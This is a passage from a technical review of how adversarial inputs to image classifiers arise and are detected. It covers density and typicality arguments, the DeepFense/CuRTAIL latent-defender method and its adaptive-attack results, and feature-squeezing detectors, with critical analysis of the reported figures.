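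The spheres are a counterexample to the general claim that every adversarial input must lie in a sparse region, but it is much less clear how closely they resemble images. Gilmer and colleagues themselves constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be that close. Nearby errors are not inevitable on the spheres either, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for that dataset.

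Later theorems extended the argument to more general data, but they need each class to be spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine one by Shafahi and co-authors. It concerns inputs whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of that space. If the density of the class never exceeds U, the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or that have an adversarial version within L2 distance ε, is at least

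1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. But if the class is concentrated enough that U reaches 1,000, the result is negative, which provides no guarantee.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes to vary the dimension while keeping the content the same. As the dimension grew, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially, so U grew and the theorem became weaker. Robust classifiers may even be possible when classes are strongly concentrated, as *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) demonstrates with artificial examples. Yet attacks on real networks became easier as the dimension grew. The 2026 paper does not establish whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

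Tightly concentrated classes leave most of the space empty, which helps detectors by making it more plausible that ordinary attacks end up there. But some adversarial inputs can still be natural. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that an attacker may find a natural image, close to the original, that the network happens to misclassify. Such inputs will exist near the boundaries between classes as long as classifiers make errors on clean data, and they need not lie in low-density regions. This argument does not show how common they are within a typical perturbation budget.

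### Predictive but fragile features

Under the sparse-region hypothesis, an adversarial input is something the network has never learned to handle. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes nearly the opposite, that the attacker exploits patterns the network has learned correctly. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label across the dataset, and a useful feature is "non-robust" if a small change to the image can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint patterns that people don't notice.

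"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which every CIFAR-10 training image was altered slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "ship". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images, where chance is 10%. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same new label, so that the visible object consistently suggested the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The new network can only have learned to classify clean images correctly from the small adversarial changes, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

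If an attack adds genuine "ship" patterns to an image, the image's latent features may look like those of a ship. This is a problem for detectors that compare latent features with the normal features of the predicted class, and it could help explain why density scores sometimes rise. The whole image could still lie where training data are sparse, because a dog with the fine patterns of a ship may be a very rare combination, even if both parts are common.

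Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples have other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to measure what share those causes account for. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting points. If an attack on the original network exploits patterns in the data, the copies should respond to it too. If it exploits a flaw specific to that network, which they call an adversarial bug, the copies should hardly respond. Their score is close to 0 when the copies don't respond to the change and close to 1 when they respond as strongly as they do to the difference between clean images of the two classes.

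| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 | Successful attacks with a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 32.3% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 0.1% |

Blind spots thus account for many of the faintest attacks but almost none at the common budget of 8 levels. They are also less stable. When the researchers designed inputs that the copies would ignore, mild crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary PGD inputs kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

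The bugs look more like the irregular, unexplored pockets that the hypothesis describes. But agreement between networks does not measure density, so the table does not show what share of attacks lie in sparse regions.

### High density is not the same as typical

Flagging low-density inputs would be unreliable even if a detector could compute density exactly, because in high dimensions samples may almost never fall near the point of highest density.

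A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows why. Each coordinate of a sample comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the log density is

log p(x) = −500 · log(2π) − ‖x‖² / 2

The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin, but samples practically never fall there. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so its distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie at distances between 30.2 and 33.0, and fewer than one in a million lies within 28. This is because the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, and up to about 31.6 this growth outweighs the fall in density. The log density is −919 at the origin and −1,419 at a distance of 31.6. That difference of 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means the density is about 10²¹⁷ times as high at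 the origin.

A detector that flags the 1% of samples with the lowest density would reject everything more than about 33.3 from the origin, but it would accept the origin itself with the best possible score. A typicality test fixes this by checking whether the log density is close to its usual value, so it flags values that are too high as well as too low. The log density of samples varies around −1,419 with a standard deviation of 22 nats, so the test would easily flag the origin.

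Even this test checks only one property. The point with 31.6 as its first coordinate and zeros everywhere else has an ordinary density, but it clearly doesn't look like a random sample. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, explains that a typical sample has many statistics close to their expected values, not just its likelihood. An attacker could also move a sample around the shell at a constant distance from the origin, as Gilmer and colleagues did on their spheres, without changing the result of either test.

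### What a learned density measures

For images, a detector has to learn the density from data, and the learned density can be higher for images unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on the objects of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would therefore accept nearly all of them.

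Glow is a flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a point z with a simple normal distribution. Its log likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second part measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first part, as they should, but much higher on the second. Making the stretching the same for every image did not fix the problem. The same failure occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and in a model trained on clothing, which scored handwritten digits higher. Glow trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images higher, so the failure is not symmetric.

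An image's simplicity seems to explain much of the density that a network assigns to it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the densities that different networks assign. Smooth, uncluttered images ranked highest in almost every case. The main exception was DINOv2, a network designed for much larger images. For four of the networks, the ranking had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.90 with a ranking by how well each image compresses as a JPEG. After training on a single complex image, iGPT ordered the test images almost as it did after training on the full dataset, with a correlation of about 0.95. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), the images with the highest density were cartoons and blurs. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), greyscale photographs had much higher densities than colour ones.

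Density models' tendency to give simple images higher likelihood may also explain some of the successes of density-based detectors. Most attacks add fine detail, which makes an image harder to compress and probably lowers its likelihood. If so, these detectors respond to noise rather than to a lack of similar training images, and they could miss an attack that smooths an image.

Attempts to fix likelihood-based detection have had mixed results. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies a typicality test to small batches of images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test could not reliably reject CIFAR-10 images without rejecting faces too. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restored the expected order of likelihoods on standard benchmarks by perturbing an input more strongly the less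 it resembles a stored set of normal images. The correction still worked when the flow received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that it depends largely on the comparison with stored images and little on the learned density.

Most of these failures concern densities over pixels. Rouhani and colleagues instead model latent features, one class at a time. Features that separate the classes well may be easier to model, although the score that favoured adversarial inputs 80% of the time on CIFAR-10 also used latent features. In either space, an attacker can optimise against the density too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirms that a likelihood threshold catches inputs from an attacker who is unaware of it. When the attack also raised the likelihood, it produced misclassified images with higher likelihoods under the density model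 than the clean originals.

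## How do modular defenders learn the normal activations of a network?

Training only requires a classifier to separate the classes, so the clean latent features of one class can be widely scattered. A distance threshold loose enough to accept them all will also accept many adversarial inputs. Modular Robust Redundancy (MRR), the method behind DeepFense and CuRTAIL, therefore retrains copies of the victim model until the clean features of each class form a tight cluster. The victim model stays unchanged and still makes the prediction, and the copies, called latent defenders, check it.

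### Building one defender

In the DeepFense paper, Rouhani and colleagues start by copying the victim model with all its weights and choosing a layer to monitor. They insert a normalisation step at that layer, which divides the feature vector f(x) by its length so that it always has length 1. They expect this to remove part of the effect of overfitting to particular training images.

Next they fine-tune the copy on clean, labelled data. The training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus an extra loss with three parts:

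γ · [ ‖C_y − f(x)‖² − Σᵢ≠y ‖Cᵢ − f(x)‖² + Σᵢ (‖Cᵢ‖ − 1)² ]

Here y is the correct class of the input x, Cᵢ is the centre of class i, and γ = 0.01 sets the weight of the extra loss. Training adjusts the centres as well as the network's weights. The first part of the loss pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its own class, and the second pushes them away from the other centres. Without the third part, training could lower the loss forever by moving the centres farther out.

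Suppose there are two classes with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an image of the first class has the features (0.6, 0.8). Its squared distance is 0.8 from its own centre and 3.2 from the other, so the bracket is 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4. If fine-tuning moves the features to (0.96, 0.28), the squared distances become 0.08 and 3.92, and the bracket falls to −3.84.

With ten classes, the formula does not quite keep the centres at length 1, although Rouhani and colleagues state that the third part does this. For every image that pulls a centre inwards, nine images of other classes push it outwards. If the classes are equally common and their features point in evenly spread directions, the loss is lowest when the centres have length 6. This is probably harmless, since the distance to a longer centre still grows with the angle between it and the features.

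The fine-tuning uses a tenth of the victim model's learning rate. According to Javaheripi's 2023 dissertation, *Holistic Algorithm and System Co-Optimization for Trustworthy and Platform-Aware Deep Learning*, it runs for as many passes through the data as the original training. Javaheripi helped to design DeepFense, and the dissertation reprints part of a later journal article on CuRTAIL.

Designers have used two measures to choose which layer to monitor. The first, from the CuRTAIL preprint by Rouhani and colleagues, is the largest eigenvalue's share of a weight matrix's spectrum. A high share means that the layer can strongly amplify a change in one direction. Javaheripi instead measures how steeply the distance from the class centre changes with the input. The end of the network was the most sensitive by that measure, and all the latent defenders in the dissertation's experiments monitor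 the second-to-last layer.

### From a percentage to a distance

The security parameter is the percentage of clean training inputs that may lie beyond the distance threshold, so setting it to 1% leaves out the farthest 1% of each class. Before measuring distances, the defender applies principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which clean features vary most. On MNIST, this reduces the features to 10 numbers.

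The CuRTAIL preprint models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, and compares the likelihood of a new input with a cut-off. DeepFense also fits the Gaussians, but its online check uses only the straight-line distance from the centre. This is simpler to compute in hardware, but treats all directions alike. The check also sets no lower limit on the distance, so an input exactly at the centre gets the best score, even if no clean input has come that close.

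In use, each defender computes its own features for the input and measures their distance from the centre of the class that the victim model predicted. If the victim model labels an altered stop sign "yield", a defender accepts the label only if its own features for the sign lie close to its "yield" centre. This also provides a second check on the label, because a perturbation computed for the victim model may not move the features of a retrained copy in the same way. In that case, the altered sign's features stay near the "stop" centre and the defender flags the input.

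### A chain of defenders

An attacker who knows about a single defender only has to mislead one more network, and further defenders add little if they all respond alike. Rouhani and colleagues therefore train them in sequence. Once defender *n* is ready, they compute for each training image

η = ∂‖C_y − fₙ(x)‖² / ∂x

and add η to the pixels, clipping any value that leaves the valid range. This moves the image away from its correct centre in defender *n*. They then train defender *n* + 1 on the altered images, with the original labels, so that it learns to keep them near the correct centre. They call the two defenders "negatively correlated", meaning that an input that misleads one should look suspicious to the other.

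Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign so that its features in the first defender move from "stop" to "yield". The second defender has trained on stop signs that the first defender's gradient pushed away from "stop". If that training carries over to the attacker's change, the sign stays near "stop" in the second defender, far from the predicted "yield". The attacker then needs one change that fools both defenders, which should require a larger perturbation.

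Each defender practises only against its immediate predecessor, so the third defender could share a weakness with the first. The practice images come from a single gradient step, which is a much weaker attack than the iterative ones an informed attacker would use.

### A separate check on the pixels

A large enough perturbation might still move an input's features to the middle of the wrong cluster in every latent defender. MRR therefore includes an input defender, which tests whether the image is made of small patterns common in the predicted class.

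For each class, the researchers cut patches from the clean training images and write the pixels of each patch as one column of a matrix Z. They then look for a dictionary D and coefficients V that minimise

½ ‖Z − DV‖² + β ‖V‖₁

where every column of D has length 1. The term ‖V‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. Each patch is then approximately a sum of a few dictionary columns. In the experiments, the researchers took 30 patches from every image, used patches of 7 by 7 pixels on MNIST and 16 by 16 on ImageNet, and gave every dictionary 225 columns.

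To check a new image, the input defender rebuilds each patch from the dictionary of the predicted class. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the column that best matches the patch, subtracts its contribution, picks the best column for what remains, and usually stops after five columns. The defender then computes the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(largest possible pixel value) − 10 · log₁₀(mean squared error)

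and raises an alarm if it is below the threshold for the class. In the experiments the researchers set this threshold so that every clean training image passed.

Suppose the dictionary rebuilds a clean digit with a typical error of 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0009 and a PSNR of 30.5 decibels. If an FGSM attack adds ±0.1 to every pixel and the dictionary cannot reproduce any of this pattern, the mean squared error rises to about 0.0109 and the PSNR drops to 19.6 decibels. Five columns are enough to reproduce the edge of a pen stroke but not a separate sign at each of 49 pixels.

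Rouhani and colleagues tested one latent defender and one input defender against FGSM attacks on MNIST. The latent defender caught very small perturbations, and the input defender helped when the perturbation size ε was above about 0.25.

### Combining the alarms

MRR combines the alarms with a noisy-OR, using the weights M₁ / (M₁ + M₀) from earlier. A defender that flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial inputs and 50 of 1,000 clean ones gets the weight 900 / 950 = 0.947. If only that defender raises an alarm, the risk score is 0.947. If a second defender with the same weight also raises one, the score is 1 − 0.053² = 0.997.

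Rouhani and colleagues interpret the weight as the probability that an input flagged by the defender is adversarial. That holds only when half of all inputs are adversarial, as in the 2,000 used to calculate the weight. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, this defender flags about 51 inputs in every 1,000, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Multiplying the values also treats the defenders' alarms as independent evidence, which they probably aren't.

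The system issues a warning at a score of 0.5. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a defender's weight is at least 0.5 whenever it flags no more clean inputs than adversarial ones, so any defender better than chance can trigger a warning alone. The noisy-OR then reduces to "warn if any defender raises an alarm", and the exact weights affect the decision only if the operator chooses a higher cut-off. At 0.95, for instance, the defender in the example could trigger a warning only if a second defender raised an alarm too.

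### What is left of "unsupervised"

Over time, the designers changed how they set the latent defenders' weights. The CuRTAIL preprint bases each defender's weight on the sensitivity of its layer, which requires no adversarial inputs. DeepFense sets the weights using inputs from several attacks. Javaheripi uses one generic gradient step against the victim model, x + ε · ∇ₓJ, so that the weights do not depend on a named attack. Since the weights rarely change the decision at the standard cut-off, using adversarial inputs to set them is a small departure from unsupervised learning.

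The chain of latent defenders departs further from unsupervised training, because every defender after the first trains on images altered using a gradient. Javaheripi calls these images "adversarial samples" of the previous defender. Aldahdooh and colleagues define a defence as unsupervised if its design and training use only clean data. The first latent defender and the input dictionaries meet this definition, but a chain of 16 defenders does not.

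However, a defender in the chain learns to keep these altered images with their original class, whereas a supervised detector learns to reject them. This is closer to adversarial training than to memorising the traces of known attacks. None of the defenders learns what an attack looks like, so there is still some reason to expect MRR to work on attacks its designers did not anticipate.

### Results against unaware attackers

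Javaheripi tested MRR on inputs from an attacker unaware of the defence. The tests used 16 latent defenders for each dataset except ImageNet, where they used one because the network and the attacks required too much computation. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| AUC by dataset | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
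| SVHN | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.961 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 0.881 | not tested | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.820 |

The 2018 magazine article by Rouhani and colleagues has the same figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and figures within 0.002 of these for MNIST. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers kept only ten of the usual thousand classes. The Carlini-Wagner results are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10 the attack's confidence setting ranged from 0 to 70, so the test included the high-confidence inputs that evade detectors that flag uncertain predictions.

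Rouhani and colleagues attribute the defenders' lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to a larger unexplored space in higher dimensions. But SVHN images have as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, and the defenders did better on SVHN against all five attacks, so the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. How tightly the clean images of a class cluster may matter as much, since loose clusters need wide thresholds.

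AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUC can still have a high false positive rate at the detection rates an operator might want. The CuRTAIL preprint reports false positive rates directly, for somewhat different victim models with one latent defender and one input defender.

| False positive rate needed to detect | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
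| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 12.0% | 17.9% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.1% | 21.1% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, Carlini-Wagner | 7.9% | 7.9% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, FGSM | 14.2% | 26.8% | 60.7% |

To catch 99% of FGSM inputs on CIFAR-10, this system would have to reject most clean images. A longer chain should improve these figures, but even 90% detection meant rejecting about one clean image in twelve.

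Rouhani and colleagues also looked at the MNIST inputs that escaped detection when the security parameter was 1%. Most came from digits that were hard to read before the attack, such as a 5 that resembled a 3 or a 4 that resembled a 9. The researchers regard these as ordinary classification errors and call for a more precise definition of adversarial inputs. A narrower definition would raise the reported detection rate, but it would not make the system safer, because an attacker who can choose the original image can choose an ambiguous one.

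### The adaptive test on MNIST

For an attacker who also knows every defender and its parameters, the designers extended the Carlini-Wagner attack. Javaheripi gives the new objective, which is to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + c · l_c(x′) + d · l_d(x′),  l_d(x′) = Σₙ max(Dₙ(x′) − τₙ, 0)

The loss l_c is low when the victim model predicts the wrong class the attacker wants. Dₙ is the distance in defender *n* from the centre of that class, and τₙ is the defender's threshold. A defender with a threshold of 0.4 adds 0.5 to l_d when the distance is 0.9, and nothing when the distance is below 0.4. The attack ran for up to 10,000 iterations and searched for suitable values of c and d in 20 rounds.

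"Defence success" in the table is the share of attacks that failed.

| Latent defenders | Defence success, 1% setting | False positives, 1% setting | Defence success, 5% setting | False positives, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.4% | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 65% | 7.8% | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

With 16 defenders, the system stopped 66% of the attacks while flagging 8.4% of clean digits, or 84% while flagging 27.6%. Both false positive rates are high for MNIST, where an ordinary classifier gets nearly every digit right.

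Attacks that succeeded against 16 defenders needed larger changes to the input than attacks on the undefended model. The L2 distance was 1.38 times as large at the 1% setting and 1.57 times as large at the 5% setting, so an attacker limited to small perturbations would probably have succeeded less often.

The table supports using several defenders rather than one strict one. Four defenders at the 1% setting stopped more attacks than one at the 5% setting (64% against 46%) and flagged slightly fewer clean digits. But going from four defenders to 16 at the 1% setting raised defence success by only two percentage points, while false positives rose by 2.3 points.

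The false positive rates show that the defenders often flag the same clean digits. If each of 16 defenders flagged a random 2.9% of clean inputs, independently of the others, the share that at least one of them flagged would be

1 − 0.971¹⁶ = 38%

The actual figure was 8.4%. At the 5% setting, the same calculation gives 68%, but the actual figure was 27.6%. The calculation assumes that all the defenders have false positive rates similar to the first one's. Several defenders tend to reject the same unusual clean digits, rather than each rejecting different ones, so the defenders are far from negatively correlated on clean inputs. This overlap makes a long chain more usable.

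A defence success of 66% means that about a third of the attempts produced an altered image that passed the defenders. It is not the chance of catching the attacker. An attacker with perfect knowledge has copies of all the defenders, can check in private whether an altered image passes, and would sensibly submit only images that do. The figure is more relevant if the attacker must alter one particular image.

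The test left out the input defenders. According to the magazine article, they are not differentiable, so a gradient attack cannot use them directly, and leaving them out made the comparison with other defences fair. The article also says they would easily detect images with large distortions. That is plausible for the largest distortions, but the experiment did not measure it, and an informed attacker would try to evade the input defenders too.

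### The comparison with three other defences

The original results table compares MRR with three defences that do not use attack examples the way a supervised detector does. MagNet rebuilds images with networks trained on clean data, and APE-GAN tries to remove the perturbation with a generative network. The third, from *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, changes how the classifier works and is trained.

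| Defence | Defence success | Perturbation relative to no defence | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, 16 defenders, 1% setting | 66% | 1.38 | 8.4% |
| MRR, 16 defenders, 5% setting | 84% | 1.57 | 27.6% |
| MagNet | 1% | 1.37 | not given |
| Efficient Defenses | 0% | 1.30 | not given |
| APE-GAN | 0% | 1.06 | not given |

The gap in defence success is very large but hard to interpret without false positive rates. A detector can reach any success rate by rejecting enough clean inputs, and MRR at the 5% setting rejects more than a quarter of them. MagNet includes a detector, so the table should report its false positive rate. For a defence that only cleans images or strengthens the classifier, the equivalent measure is any loss of accuracy on clean data, which is also missing.

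The defences differ much less in the perturbation column. MagNet, which stopped almost no attacks, forced the attacker to make changes 1.37 times as large, practically the same as MRR with 16 defenders at the 1% setting. MRR's advantage at that setting is that more attacks failed altogether.

The accounts also differ on what the attackers knew. The DeepFense paper describes the whole comparison as white-box, as does the list of tables in Rouhani's thesis. The magazine article and Javaheripi's dissertation label only the attack on MRR as white-box. They call the attacks on the other three defences "gray-box", meaning that the attacker knew the type of defence but not its parameters. The later label is presumably a correction, and it favours MRR because the other defences failed against a less informed attacker.

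The comparison is also weaker evidence for MRR because different people probably ran the attacks. Javaheripi connects the gray-box attacks to a paper in which Carlini and Wagner set out to break the other three defences. The magazine article also credits that paper with showing that MagNet raises the required distortion by only 37%, which matches the 1.37 in the table. The figures for those defences therefore probably come from outsiders who had adapted their attack to each one. MRR's own designers ran the attack on MRR, following the same procedure. The table shows that MRR withstood a version of an attack that had broken the other three defences, but not how it would fare against someone equally determined to break it.

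### The cost of the extra networks

Each latent defender needs about as much computation as the victim model, so a system with 16 of them needs roughly 17 times the computation of the victim model alone. The smallest arrangement in the CuRTAIL preprint, with one latent defender and one input defender run in sequence, doubles the execution time. But the defenders do not depend on one another's results in use, so they can run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity.

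DeepFense uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for a particular task. A program sets the number of defenders within limits on delay, memory and multiplier blocks. For example, if a chip has 2,400 multiplier blocks and each defender uses 300, eight defenders fit side by side. The program can fit more by giving each one fewer blocks, if they remain fast enough.

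On SVHN, an ordinary ARM processor could check 1,400 images a second with one defender. The larger of two FPGAs ran eight defenders at the same speed, which raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96. This is the clearest practical case for the special hardware, because the ARM processor could only run a mediocre detector at that speed.

The FPGAs were also more energy-efficient. Rouhani and colleagues compared how many images each device processed per second per watt, using one latent and one input defender. The smaller FPGA processed 2.74 times as many as the stronger of two small computer boards with its graphics processor in use, and the larger FPGA processed 41.5 times as many. The power figures for the FPGAs are estimates from design software.

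These results come from small networks, and the SVHN victim model has only two convolutional layers. Copying the whole network becomes less attractive as the victim model grows. The designers used only one defender for a ten-class version of ImageNet, although more defenders improved detection on the other datasets.

### The journal version and outside tests

Javaheripi and four co-authors, including Rouhani, published a journal article on CuRTAIL online in September 2020 and in an issue dated March–April 2021. Its abstract describes an evaluation against adaptive attacks by an adversary who knows everything about the victim model and the defenders. The part that Javaheripi reprints adds to DeepFense in several ways, including the CIFAR-100 results, the gradient-based measure of layer sensitivity and the more generic way of setting weights. Its adaptive test still covers only MNIST, with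 the same figures as the DeepFense paper.

The reprint also mentions that an attacker can use MRR to deny service, because MRR rejects suspicious inputs without correcting them. Better detection would not remove this weakness. An attacker who cannot make a car read a stop sign as "yield" could still alter the sign so that the car refuses to read it.

The designers released code in 2017 and, in the 2018 magazine article, invited others to attack the defended models. Hardware researchers were still citing Rouhani and colleagues in 2024, including in a paper on speeding up groups of networks that defend against attacks, but citing the defence is not the same as testing it. All the performance figures for MRR given here come from people who helped design it.

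An outside test of MRR would matter a great deal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. MRR's evidence against informed attackers also comes from its developers' own tests, which used one attack method on the easiest of the datasets.

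## Can a cleaned or simplified copy of an input expose an attack?

Modular Robust Redundancy compares an input with a stored description of normal data. Other detectors round, blur or rebuild the input itself and check how much changes. They rely on adversarial perturbations being fragile, as Kurakin and colleagues found, and on clean images usually keeping their label after mild processing.

These detectors miss an attack when the perturbation survives the processing, and they raise false alarms when the processing changes the network's prediction for clean images.

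### Rounding and blurring

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector removes some of it with simple filters they call squeezers.

One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. An ordinary image uses 8 bits per value, or 256 levels. To reduce this to i bits, the squeezer multiplies each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, a value of 0.62 becomes 9.3, then 9, then 0.60. With 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white.

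Rounding pixels to 1 bit works well on MNIST because most pixels are already nearly black or white. A change of 0.3 has no effect after rounding if the original value was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Against the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, this rounding raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Rounding works less well on colour photographs because they have many intermediate values. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 17 apart on the usual scale of 255. Suppose an attack raises every value by 4 on that scale and the original values are evenly spread. About 4 in 17 values then cross a rounding boundary, and each jumps by 17. The average change is still 4, so rounding has made the perturbation coarser but not smaller.

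Two other squeezers smooth the image:

- A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A single white pixel in a dark 3 by 3 window disappears, because the median of the nine values is dark.
- Non-local means searches a larger area, such as 11 by 11 pixels, for patches that resemble the one around the pixel, and averages them. Random noise tends to cancel out, while edges remain.

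Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, without trying to evade the squeezers. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each kind of squeezing. The Carlini-Wagner and JSMA rows cover attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Input | No squeezing | 4-bit rounding | 2 by 2 median | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
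| BIM | 8% | 29% | 56% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 72% | 83% | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 69% | 84% | 80% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| JSMA | 0% | 23% | 84% | 44% |
| Clean images | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, such as JSMA, because a large change is still large after rounding. The median filter removes most of these isolated pixels, but it also reduces accuracy on clean images the most.

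Squeezing works least well against the oldest attacks, FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because they make larger changes than newer attacks. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM, which made smaller changes on CIFAR-10 than the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack by both L2 and L-infinity distance. Even so, the median filter restored the right label far less often for BIM. Something besides size must also matter, perhaps how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary.

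### Comparing two predictions

A squeezer is a poor defence if the system simply classifies the squeezed copy. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but 1-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Their detector therefore compares the prediction for the original with the prediction for the squeezed copy:

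score = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(squeezed x)|

Here pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. The score is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if each gives all its probability to a different class.

Suppose a clean stop sign gets the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and its squeezed copy gets 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An adversarial version gets 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, but squeezing brings the prediction back to 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. The adversarial version's score is 0.73 + 0.75 + 0.02 = 1.50.

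Because different squeezers undo different attacks, the detector applies several and keeps the highest score. It flags an input if that score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that no more than 5% of clean training images are flagged. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST but 1.14 on CIFAR-10. So for about one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty, squeezing moved at least 57% of the predicted probability to other classes.

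Such a high threshold lets some attacks through even when squeezing works perfectly. If an attack leaves "yield" at 0.51 and "stop" at 0.49, and the squeezed copy gets 1.00 for "stop", the score is only 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02. An input just past the boundary, like those DeepFool produces, can therefore go undetected. A separate check for low confidence could catch it, but it would also reject ambiguous clean images.

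Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean data, but they chose the combination of squeezers based on its results against eleven attacks. The method needs no training, but a detector with three squeezers runs the victim model four times for each input.

### Matching the filter to the image

A filter strong enough to expose attacks on handwritten digits can distort photographs so much that it causes false alarms. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this on FGSM inputs in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*. They divided the brightness scale into equal intervals and replaced all values in each interval with a single value. On MNIST, the detector caught 94% of attacks with two intervals but only 7% with six. On ImageNet photographs, two intervals also caught 94%, but 42% of the alarms were false. Six intervals caught 85%,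 with 9% of alarms false.

They therefore choose the filter by the image's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8 bits. For colour images, the detector averages the entropies of the red, green and blue channels.

| Entropy | Brightness intervals | Smoothing |
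|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | no |
| above 5 | 6 | yes |

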